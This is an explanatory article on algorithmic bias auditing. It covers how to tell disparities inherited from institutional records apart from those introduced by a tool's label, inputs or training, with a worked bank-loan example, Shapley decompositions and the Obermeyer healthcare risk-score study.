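# Telling inherited institutional bias apart from bias the model introduces

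## How a decision tool picks up bias, and from where

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system that scores or sorts people treats groups such as races, sexes or social classes unequally, or is more accurate for some groups than others. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to screen job applications. In most of these tools, a program searches an institution's past cases for patterns that go with a recorded result, and staff then use those patterns to score new people. Auditors have found gaps between groups in all three fields, and people tend to argue over whether the tool created the gap or copied one that the institution already had.

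A repair that works on one cause of bias can do nothing about another. Suresh and Guttag (2021) imagine two cases in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. In the first, a medical researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds the records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. In the second, a co-worker who is hiring laboratory technicians builds a model from résumés and the ratings people gave them, and it classifies few women as suitable. He also adds many more women, but nothing changes, because the raters' view of women affects every record he adds. He could not have learned this from measuring the gap alone. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) argue in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* that the usual checks in health care measure differences between groups without revealing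 their source, and so give too little guidance on how to fix them.

### One applicant's path through a tool

A hypothetical applicant, Dana, runs a food stall and asks a bank for a small loan. The bank wants to know whether she will repay it. What an institution wants to know about a person is called the target outcome. Nobody can observe it on the day she applies, so the bank's developers search the records of past customers for a column that can stand for failure to repay. They pick "account went to a collections agency within two years". This column is the label, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. It is a proxy label because it only stands in for the target outcome. Branch managers decide when to call the agency. If managers in Dana's part of town call after one missed payment while managers elsewhere wait for three, the label exaggerates default among her neighbours. Label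 bias is a gap between the proxy label and the target outcome that differs systematically between groups.

The bank's records of past customers are also incomplete, because the bank knows how a loan turned out only if it made the loan. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for cases where an institution records outcomes only for people who received a particular earlier decision. If loan officers used to reject most stallholders, the few they approved may be a poor guide to whether Dana would repay.

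Next the developers choose the inputs, the facts about each applicant that the model may use. The facts they leave out can matter as much as the ones they include. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes an employer that records which high school applicants attended but not how they did there. American schools remain segregated by race, and minority students attend worse ones on average, so a model with only the school's name may rank fewer minority applicants highly than a model with individual results would. A bank makes the same mistake if it has Dana's postcode but not her takings.

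The next step is training, in which a program adjusts the weight on each input until its predictions match the past labels as closely as possible, usually on average over everybody. If the database holds few stallholders, the estimate for them is based on little evidence. If income relates to repayment differently for stallholders than for salaried people, a single formula will tend to fit the salaried majority. The resulting formula produces Dana's score, which the bank compares with a threshold to decide yes or no. With a stricter threshold, the bank refuses more people who would default, but also more who would have repaid.

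A loan officer sees a "high risk" flag on Dana's application. Officers can overrule flags, and if they do so more readily for customers who remind them of themselves, they create a gap that was not in the scores. Dana's refusal then becomes a record, and the bank will never find out whether she would have repaid. Suresh and Guttag draw the whole process as a cycle for this reason. They give the example of a factory that monitors one site more closely than the others, finds more errors there, and uses those errors to justify even more monitoring.

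### Five sources

What can go wrong for Dana falls into five kinds, according to where it begins:

- A real difference between groups in the world. Her neighbours may have thinner savings, and so default more often after a bad month, however carefully the bank keeps its books.
- Distorted or incomplete records, such as those of the impatient branch managers and of the applicants who never got a loan.
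- Design choices: the label, the inputs and the threshold.
- Estimation error in training, from too few cases or from a formula that suits the majority.
- Use, meaning how people and organisations configure the tool and act on its output.

Distorted records lead to inherited bias, a disparity already present in an institution's past decisions, records or practices, which the tool passes on. Design choices and estimation error lead to introduced bias, a disparity that would be smaller or absent if the developers had designed or trained the tool differently on the same records. A use effect is a disparity that arises from how the tool is used. Setting the threshold is a design choice if the vendor does it and a choice about use if the bank does.

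Real differences between groups are hard to describe in these terms, and scholars disagree about whether to call them bias at all. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that women carry more of the burden of child care than men, and hold that group differences in a dataset do not by themselves prove that its use is discriminatory in a legal sense. Suresh and Guttag put such differences first on their list, as "historical bias", because a model can reflect the world accurately and still do harm. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), which contains an earlier version of the list, uses the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women were 5 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Whether the search results should match that figure is a question about values that better measurement will not answer.

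### Measuring the gap

Suppose the bank, as an experiment, lends to 2,000 applicants regardless of their scores, so that it learns the outcome for everyone. The numbers are invented. Dana belongs to group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later went to collections | 250 | 125 |
| Flagged, did not go to collections | 250 | 125 |
| Not flagged, later went to collections | 50 | 75 |
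| Not flagged, did not go to collections | 450 | 675 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome, here going to collections, occurs. It is 30 per cent in group A (300 of 1,000) and 20 per cent in group B. The selection rate is the share who would get the good on offer, here a loan for anyone without a flag. It is 50 per cent in group A and 75 per cent in group B. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people for whom the outcome did not occur. It is 36 per cent in group A (250 of 700) and 16 per cent in group B (125 of 800). A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. This tool is calibrated because half of the flagged applicants and a tenth of the rest went to collections in both groups.

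So the tool is fair by one measure and lopsided by two others, and the table can't show why, because different explanations fit the same counts. Group A may really default more. Or 100 of its 300 collections cases may have been customers who would have caught up if managers had been as patient with them as with group B. True default would then be 20 per cent in both groups. If the tool had flagged all 100 of them, 30 per cent of flagged applicants in group A (150 of 500) would truly default, against 50 per cent in group B, so the tool would be calibrated for the label but not for true default.

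### Older maps of the same ground

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias by origin in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), before the current tools existed. They called a system unfairly discriminatory if it denies people an opportunity or a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds, and they described three ways this happens. Preexisting bias exists independently of the system, and usually before it, in society or in the people who design the software. Technical bias comes from the technology itself, such as a screen too small to show all the options or a crude formal version of a complicated concept. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for example when designers supply written instructions to users who cannot read.

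Suresh and Guttag divide the process more finely, by stage. Their historical bias is the real difference in the world. Representation bias (too few cases from some group) and measurement bias (features or labels that are poor proxies, or poorer for some groups) cover most of what can be wrong with records, although measurement bias also includes the designer's choice of proxy. Aggregation bias (one formula for groups that need different ones) and learning bias (a training method that widens gaps in performance) both arise in training. Deployment bias arises in use. Evaluation bias, which means testing a model on unrepresentative data, is not one of the five sources because a bad test fails to catch a gap but doesn't create it.

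They also write the process as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* draws people from the population. Measurement functions *r* and *t* turn real features and real outcomes into recorded ones. Training produces *f*, which maps recorded features to recorded labels, and *h* turns the output of *f*, together with whatever else the decision-maker knows, into a decision. Collecting more data of the same kind changes only *s*. The heart-attack model had a fault in *s*, but the hiring model's fault was in *t*, so adding résumés that went through the same *t* could not correct it.

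### Why the border is in dispute

Bias in a real case can arise at more than one stage. The philosopher Catherine Stinson's *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) discusses Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected potholes during car rides so that a city could send repair crews. Wealthier districts had more smartphones. This could be called preexisting bias, because the unequal ownership of phones came first, technical bias, because the app needed features of certain phones, or emergent bias, because the designers misjudged who would use it. Stinson argues that part of the trouble is that people confuse where the bias is in a system with who is to blame for it. A dataset can be faulty even if the people who gathered it acted responsibly, and a programmer's good intentions do not guarantee a sound model.

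Inherited and introduced bias are hardest to tell apart when a designer picks a distorted record as the label. The gap at Dana's bank arose only because of both an institutional fault, the managers' impatience, and a design fault, the choice of the collections column. The words "on the same records" in the definition of introduced bias help somewhat. If the database also held a plain count of missed payments, the developers could have used that instead, and any part of the gap that the switch would have removed is introduced. That part is also inherited, because patient managers would have prevented it too. If the bank kept no better column, the fault is inherited, though the developers could still have declined to build the tool.

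A model's design can introduce bias, though a popular view among AI researchers attributes nearly all bias to the data. In June 2020, after a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that such systems "are biased when data is biased" and that the same one trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson's best counterexample is the grading of British school-leavers that year. The pandemic had cancelled the final exams, and an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to bring them into line with earlier results. The data included every school's exam history, but the model tied each pupil so closely to it that nobody at a school without a previous A* could receive one. Grades at private schools rose on average, and those at state schools in poor neighbourhoods fell.

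Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that a model's design can contribute to bias along with its data. People who train models accept that technical choices affect overall accuracy, and she sees no reason why those choices should spread errors evenly. The experiments she cites suggest that they do not. Compressing a network to save memory preserved its performance on common features but worsened it on rare ones. A privacy technique that adds noise during training reduced accuracy more on darker faces, and on tweets in African-American English, than on the rest. Stopping training early also hurts accuracy more on unusual cases, because a network learns them late. Hooker accepts that data matters, but repairing it requires knowing in advance which attribute is causing trouble and having that attribute labelled throughout. Because this is rarely feasible,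 she concludes that harm in practice comes from the data and the model together.

Kleinberg and colleagues seem at first to hold the opposite. They separate the *trainer*, the procedure that builds a tool, from the *screener*, the finished formula that scores people, and say of the screener that "by itself, it cannot add more bias". All the discrimination enters through what humans choose: the outcome to predict, the inputs, and the training procedure, including its data. A police force that trains a hiring model on arrests will recruit officers who are good at arrests, and one that trains it on rapport with the community will recruit others. (In an appendix they show that any discrimination in the screening divides completely among these three choices. The measured gap need not, since part of it may come from average differences between groups that arose outside the decision.)

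Much of this disagreement is about wording. Compressing a network is a human choice about training, so Hooker's cases already fit on Kleinberg and colleagues' list. The two still differ over how to catch a bad choice. Kleinberg and colleagues would check the training step by having an outsider retrain the model with the same outcome, inputs and data, and see whether the result predicts significantly better. A compressed model that does well on common cases and badly on rare ones could pass that check if the outsider looked only at overall accuracy. It seems safer to compare errors group by group. How often this matters will depend on the tool. Hooker's evidence comes largely from neural networks that process images and text, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind data like a spreadsheet of past employees.

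Tech Policy Press' *Getting Beyond Minimizing Harms of Algorithmic Systems* raises a more radical objection. It asks whether the problem with Amazon's recruiting tool, which favoured men, lay in the training data, an employee's choice of algorithm, the exclusion of women from the technology sector, or the belief that an algorithm can be fair. It concludes that people who claim to locate such problems are really creating them. That goes too far, but nothing in Dana's refusal singles out one link in the causal chain as *the* cause, so whoever names one is choosing which link to imagine changing.

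An attribution makes the choice explicit by estimating how much of a disparity would disappear if one source changed and the rest stayed fixed. Some of these estimates are easy to make. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that anyone with access to a screening algorithm can change one fact about an applicant and run it again, which nobody can do with a hiring manager, and that the training algorithm can be rerun in the same way if the law makes firms keep their training data. To see what would change if Dana's bank had used missed payments as its label, the developers can train a second model and compare the two. To measure the effect of showing loan officers the flag, the bank could hide it from half of them at random. It is harder to estimate what would have changed if managers in every branch had waited for three missed payments, because retraining cannot recover what the impatient managers'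 customers would have done with more time. That estimate has to rest on evidence from outside the collections column or on assumptions about what is missing from it.

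## Dividing a measured gap among its sources

Dividing a gap among its sources requires a benchmark for what the tool's results should have been. Dana's bank flagged half of group A and a quarter of group B. One critic may say the two rates should be equal, and another that loan officers treated the groups more evenly before the tool arrived. Others may accept some gap but object that the tool's gap is larger than the one in the bank's records, or larger than the actual difference in repayment. These critics are using different benchmarks, and a tool can meet one and fail another.

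### Four benchmarks

Equal selection is the easiest benchmark to apply because the auditor needs no outcome data. Under the criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the auditor compares the groups' selection rates or, if the tool produces only a score, the share of each group that scores above the sample's median.

An auditor who uses the training record as the benchmark compares the gap in past decisions with the gap in the model's predictions. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) sorts the results into types, including a match, an amplification and a reversal. According to the paper, a match suggests that the gap comes from the institution's practices, while an amplification gives a court reason to examine the model's design.

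The human process that the tool replaced is the natural benchmark for someone deciding whether to adopt or drop the tool. The target outcome is the hardest benchmark to use, because the auditor must know how much the groups really differ in it.

A simulated hiring screener shows how much the verdict on a model can depend on the comparison used. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2025), Li, Raymond and Bergman used records from a Fortune 500 firm that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained a model on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whom the firm would hire, then had it choose whom to interview from later applicants. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants, 9.4 per cent of the recruiters' interviewees, under 5 per cent of hires and 4.2 per cent of the people the model chose. The model therefore fails when compared with equal selection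 or with the recruiters, but comes close to the hiring record it learned from.

It is unclear how well the model's choices match the target outcome. Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 32 per cent of the applicants the model chose, compared with 10 per cent of those the recruiters chose, so the model chose better by the firm's standard. But managers decided who met that standard, and the researchers had performance ratings for only a small number of the people hired.

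Even when a model's selections match the firm's past record, its design may still contribute to the gap. From the same starting data, Li and colleagues built a second model that gives extra credit to applicants who differ from those it has already seen. Black and Hispanic applicants received 24.3 per cent of its interviews, and its estimated hire rate was 27 per cent. The firm's past hiring therefore did not make the first model's 4.2 per cent share for these applicants inevitable.

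Even "the human process" can mean more than one comparison. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which allegations of child neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. Before the score arrived, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, estimate that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. They also compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment, and there the gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. (Their stand-in for maltreatment is placement in foster care within six months of staying at home, which is itself partly the agency's doing.)

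Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the score had decided alone. Investigating every child who scored 15 or more would have meant investigating 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 points. Workers who saw the score investigated 61.8 per cent of Black children and 52.8 per cent of white children. That gap of 9 points was slightly smaller than the 11.3-point gap before the tool, when the rates were 52.5 and 41.2 per cent. The score-alone result is hypothetical, since the county never let the score decide alone, and the cutoff of 15 produces one of the largest gaps of those the study tried. However, the study found a larger gap for the score alone at every cutoff from 10 up.

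### Kleinberg and colleagues' four terms

Once an auditor has chosen a benchmark, the next job is to split the distance from it. Kleinberg and colleagues do this with a short equation in the appendix to their article. They reuse some of the letters in Suresh and Guttag's chain of functions, but with other meanings:

- *x* is a complete description of an applicant, including facts that nobody recorded.
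- *p*(*x*) is the share of the advantaged group that fits the description *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the share of the disadvantaged group that does.
- *f*(*x*) is the target outcome for an applicant of that description. Kleinberg and colleagues have a worker's productivity in mind. For Dana's bank it is the percentage chance of repaying.
- *g*(*x*) is the outcome that the designer chose to measure instead. At the bank it is the percentage chance of staying out of collections.
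- *r*(*x*) is the reduced description, meaning the inputs that the model receives.
- *h* is the formula that the designer would like to apply to those inputs to predict *g*.
- *t* is the estimate of *h* that training produces from the data available.
- The ring ∘ joins two steps. *t*∘*r* means "reduce the description with *r*, then apply *t*", and the result is the applicant's score.
- *D*(*v*), for any quantity *v*, is its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Written out, it is the sum over all descriptions *x* of [*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] × *v*(*x*).

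The gap in average scores is then

*D*(*t*∘*r*) = *D*(*f*) + [*D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*)] + [*D*(*h*∘*r*) − *D*(*g*)] + [*D*(*t*∘*r*) − *D*(*h*∘*r*)]

The equation holds for any numbers, because every term on the right except *D*(*t*∘*r*) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so cancels. It is useful because each bracket corresponds to something a designer did.

This example uses new invented figures for Dana's bank. 90 per cent of applicants with savings repay, and 80 per cent of those without savings do. In group B, the advantaged group, 60 per cent have savings, compared with 40 per cent in group A. The average chance of repaying is 86 per cent in group B and 84 per cent in group A, so *D*(*f*) is 2 points. Collections records match true default in group B, but impatient managers send an extra 4 per cent of group A's customers to the collections agency. This lowers group A's average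 chance of staying out of collections to 80 per cent, so *D*(*g*) is 6 points. A short application form that omits stallholders' takings raises the gap to 8 points, and training the model on few stallholders raises it to 10.

| Part of the gap | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Structural difference | *D*(*f*) | 2 |
| Choice of outcome | *D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*) = 6 − 2 | 4 |
| Choice of inputs | *D*(*h*∘*r*) − *D*(*g*) = 8 − 6 | 2 |
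| Training | *D*(*t*∘*r*) − *D*(*h*∘*r*) = 10 − 8 | 2 |
| Gap in average scores | *D*(*t*∘*r*) | 10 |

Any of these parts can be negative. Leaving out inputs often narrows a gap, because more people from different groups then have the same inputs. Suppose *h* gives each applicant the average result of everyone with an identical form. The shorter form then widens the gap only if, among people with identical forms, those in group A tend to stay out of collections more than those in group B. That could happen if many stallholders have healthy takings that the form doesn't record.

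The same figures put the tool 10 points from equal average scores, 8 points from the target outcome and 4 points from the training record. The fourth benchmark, the human process, isn't in the equation, so the bank would need a separate figure for the gap in the loan officers' own ratings. If that gap was 12 points, the tool has narrowed it by 2.

A match does not show that the model's design is sound. If the short form had added 2 points and training had taken 2 away, the scores would differ by 6 points, as the collections column does. An auditor comparing the two might blame the branch managers for the whole gap, although the form had added to it and the developers had chosen the column.

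### The order of change

Kleinberg and colleagues change the outcome first, then the inputs, then the training, but the algebra doesn't require that order. Suppose the bank could build a model that used the short form but predicted true repayment, and the gap was 3 points. The short form would then add 1 point to the starting gap of 2, and switching the outcome to collections would add 5 more, bringing the gap to 8.

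| | Outcome changed first | Inputs changed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of outcome | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Choice of inputs | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both together | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Collections alone adds 4 points and the short form alone adds 1, but together they add 6. The extra point appears only when the bank makes both choices, and a step-by-step calculation assigns it to whichever choice it adds second.

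*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) considers this problem in banking, where a forecast of credit losses can differ from one year to the next when the loans, the economic scenario and the models have all changed. Analysts often do a "walk", in which they swap in one new input at a time, rerun the forecast and attribute the resulting change to that input. The parts always add up exactly to the total change, which makes the walk look authoritative, but swapping the inputs in a different order can give materially different parts. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) makes the same point in general terms and finds no theoretical reason to prefer one order over the others.

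The usual solution is to average over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In the example, it assigns 4.5 points to the outcome and 1.5 to the inputs. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) proves that a version for groups of factors is the only rule that meets four conditions. Applied to a gap, the conditions are roughly that the parts add up to the whole, a choice that never changes the gap gets nothing, two choices with identical effects get equal parts, and when two gaps are added together, each choice's part of the total is the sum of its parts of the two gaps. Researchers already use the method on biased models. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021), for instance, splits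 a model's gap among the causal paths that lead from group membership to the prediction.

The figures of 4.5 and 1.5 are averages over only two orders, both with training last. To treat training the same way as the other two choices, the bank would need the gap for all eight combinations of the three choices, and the example gives only five. In general, *k* choices need 2 to the power *k* gaps, so ten choices need 1,024.

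Mei and Lin add that every combination must be meaningful and possible to run. This condition fails more often than one might expect. If the bank replaces a yes-or-no label with a count of missed payments, it may have to change its training method too, so it can't vary the label while holding the training fixed. Mei and Lin advise treating such tied choices as one. Grouping can change the shares, and when they discuss calculations that keep related inputs together, they recommend fixing the groups before looking at the results. That seems wise in a dispute where a vendor and a bank would each prefer to blame a particular source.

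An average over orders can also hide the fact that a source widens the gap under one order and narrows it under another. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to split a gap between two groups into a part due to their different characteristics and a part due to different results for people with the same characteristics. The analyst has to take one group as the reference, which amounts to choosing an order. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, the hospital death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. The patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference, but took 0.7 points away when men were.

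Averaging the two gives 0.7 points, or a fifth of the gap, but hides the fact that the two calculations have opposite signs. This example is weak evidence, because neither the total gap nor the negative figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. But Quintero and colleagues ran the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients, and at least one part changed sign between the two calculations in 27 of them with ordinary linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained model. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They also prove that reversals can occur with unlimited data, so a larger sample will not necessarily remove them. They recommend always reporting both calculations.

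### Reporting a single percentage

Someone at Dana's bank will want to know what percentage of the gap is due to the label. Correct answers range from 40 to 62.5 per cent. The label accounts for 4 or 5 points of a 10-point gap, depending on the order, which is 40 or 50 per cent. If the writer sets aside the structural difference and divides by the remaining 8 points, the figures become 50 and 62.5 per cent. The vendor who chose the label can therefore quote the lowest figure and a customer's lawyer the highest, and both figures will be correct.

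Percentages are even more confusing when one part is negative. If training had narrowed the gap from 8 points to 4, the outcome's 4 points would be 100 per cent of the final gap, the inputs and the structural difference would each be 50 per cent, and training would be minus 100 per cent.

The order is less arbitrary when the bank is choosing a repair, because the bank starts from the tool it has. Replacing collections with true repayment, while keeping the short form, would cut the gap by 5 points, from 8 to 3. Lengthening the form, while keeping collections, would cut it by 2 points, from 8 to 6. Neither repair affects the 2 points from training. Both figures are attributions in the strict sense, but making both repairs removes 6 points rather than 7, since either one removes the extra point that needs both faults. The Shapley figure of 4.5 doesn't match the effect of any repair the bank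 could make. It is better suited to sharing out responsibility, say between a vendor who chose the label and a bank that designed the form.

Anyone who reports one percentage should therefore name the benchmark, the order and the total they divided by. It would be better to publish the gap in points for each combination they ran, because readers can calculate the shares from those gaps but not the other way around.

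### Where the equation stops

The invented figures include *D*(*f*), which real institutions seldom have. Without it, the bank can't tell how much of the 6-point gap in collections is real and how much is distortion. Separating the two requires a second measure of the target outcome, such as patients' test results when the label is their medical costs. The Shapley calculation also needs the true outcome, *f*, for four of its eight combinations. Without *f*, an auditor can separate the inputs' share of the gap from the training's share but can't assign a share to the outcome.

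Calling *D*(*f*) structural also does not settle who is responsible for it. Group A may have smaller savings partly because this bank and others refused credit to the group's businesses for years. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may want to reduce the structural difference as well as the three kinds of bias from design.

*D* compares average scores, so it can miss gaps in lending decisions that a threshold creates. Suppose everyone in group B scores 50, while half of group A scores 30 and half scores 70. The averages are equal and every term could be zero, yet a bank that lends only above 60 will approve half of group A and nobody in group B. *D* can also miss errors about individuals. If the bank shuffled the scores at random within each group, *D*(*t*∘*r*) would stay the same, though the scores would no longer help the bank tell good borrowers from bad ones within either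 group.

The equation also leaves out what people do with the score. In Allegheny County, the gap was 20 points using the score alone and 9 points once people made the decisions.

### What an auditor can divide

How much of this an auditor can do depends largely on the access the institution grants. In their textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan classify tests for discrimination partly by the access they require, and warn that outside researchers can observe few of the steps in a real system and manipulate even fewer. The institution itself is also limited in what it can study.

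With scores alone, an auditor can measure a gap but not divide it among its sources. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that a court can compute a difference in selection rates from a deployed tool's results without knowing the true outcomes, whereas measuring accuracy requires them. The auditor also can't change an applicant's postcode and see how the score changes. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) looks for ways to estimate each input's contribution when the auditor can't intervene on the model. If outcomes are available for everyone with a score, the auditor can at least separate the gap in the label from what the model added to it.

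The training data shows how many cases each group contributed, which columns the developers didn't use, and whether another column shows a different pattern from the label. An auditor could train a substitute model on it, but the substitute's gap may differ from that of the vendor's model. Sometimes even the institution can't reconstruct an earlier version of its system. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that search engines and online advertisers retrain so continually that they may not store enough information to reconstruct the system as it was on a given day.

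Someone who can retrain the model can run experiments. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) describes several on models that outline tumours in medical images. The models did well on younger patients only about 70 per cent as often as on older ones. Several explanations were plausible, since the younger patients' tumours were 66 per cent larger and varied more in size. The researchers trained one model on 349 patients from each age group to remove any difference in numbers. They trained another on 143 easy cases and 206 hard ones from each group to remove a difference in difficulty. They also trained a model on labels they knew were biased, and the gap widened. They had gold-standard labels to check the others against, which Dana's bank lacks.

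The table applies these levels of access to the bank's 10-point gap, assuming the auditor knows each applicant's group and, from the second row down, has the recorded outcome for everyone.

| What the auditor has | What they can attribute | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Nothing. They can measure the 10 points, and compare them with equal scores or with the old human ratings if those survive. | Any part of the gap |
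| Scores and recorded outcomes | 6 points to the label and whatever lies behind it, and 4 to the model | The 6 points between real difference and distorted label, or the 4 between inputs and training |
| The training data as well | Rough estimates for the choice of label, inputs and sample, from other columns, group sizes and a substitute model | The exact effect of each choice on the vendor's own model |
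| Power to retrain as well | The effect of each label, set of inputs and training method that the records allow, in every order | The real difference, unless someone recorded the target outcome, and anything staff do with the score |

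## Testing the label: the healthcare risk score

An American hospital had a second measure of the target outcome, which Dana's bank lacked. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores a commercial tool had given the hospital's patients, along with the tool's inputs, its label and the patients' medical records. These data let them check whether patients with equal scores were equally sick, and then retrain the model on other labels to see who would be selected instead.

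Health systems use the tool to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programme is expensive, so the hospital rationed it by score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

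The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The target outcome was need for care, and the label was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The model predicted that spending from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, and did not use race as an input.

An audit that compared only selection rates would have found no bias against Black patients. They made up 11.9 per cent of the yearly records but 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off, so the tool selected them more often than white patients. But they were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, so a higher selection rate could still leave them with fewer places than their health warranted.

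### Equal scores, unequal health

The first step is to check calibration on the label, which is cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. If their costs had differed, the model would have been failing at its task, and its inputs or training would have been the first places to look for the cause. The second step is to compare the target outcome at equal scores, where the two groups differed.

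| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the coming year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the coming year, in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. A count of conditions depends on what doctors diagnose, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same risk score, Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Judging by earlier studies of diabetes, the gap in long-term blood sugar implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

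A tool can be right about cost and wrong about health only if the relationship between cost and health differs between groups. The third step is to check for that difference by comparing spending among equally sick people. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the particular conditions fixed. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. This gap would not have shown up in overall averages, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

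Obermeyer and colleagues draw on other research for the likely reasons that less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Poorer patients can struggle to get to a clinic or to take time off work, even with insurance. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust doctors. The hospital's data can't show how much each of these contributed, but the label test doesn't depend on that, because a model that predicts spending correctly will rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one whatever the reasons.

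### What the 46.5 per cent means

To show how the gap affected places on the programme, the researchers ran a simulation that swapped white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

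Those 28.8 points show how badly the ranking served sick Black patients near the cut-off, but they do not measure the effect of the label. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model could have known in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black ones, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off never got a place. Estimating the effect of a different label requires training a model on it.

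### Swapping the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs and training method and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

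| Label | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions raises the Black share by 12.6 percentage points. Nothing else changed, so the whole increase can be attributed to the label. The right baseline is 14.1 per cent rather than the commercial tool's 17.7 per cent, because the manufacturer trained that tool on national data. Comparing it with the new health model would mix the effect of the label with the effect of the training data.

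The three models did about equally well at finding expensive and sick patients, with at most 4.4 points between the best and worst on any measure. A developer comparing the labels on overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one, yet the choice of label nearly doubled the number of Black patients in the top group.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis itself on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. At the researchers' suggestion, it kept its sample, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. This is good evidence that the label caused most of the problem, although the result slightly overstates the improvement because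 the manufacturer measured success by health, which was part of the new label.

### How much the doctors corrected

Doctors could have made up for a poor score, because they knew their patients and decided whether many of them enrolled. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the programme had kept the same enrolment rate in each band of scores but chosen patients at random within it, 18.3 per cent would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the doctors as redressing a small part of the bias, but the 0.9-point difference was not statistically significant by their test (P = 0.83).

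Even with the flawed score still setting the bands, the programme could have enrolled a much higher share of Black patients. The share would have been 26.9 per cent if the programme had taken the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band. Doctors may not be responsible for all of the shortfall, since enrolment also depended on things like which practice a patient attended.

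### Inherited or introduced?

The hospital's billing records accurately showed what insurers and patients had spent, and became misleading only when the tool used them to measure need. The disparity was inherited, because the health system's spending was unequal before the tool existed. It was also introduced by the tool, because the hospital had diagnoses that could have served as the label, and using them moved the Black share by 12.6 points.

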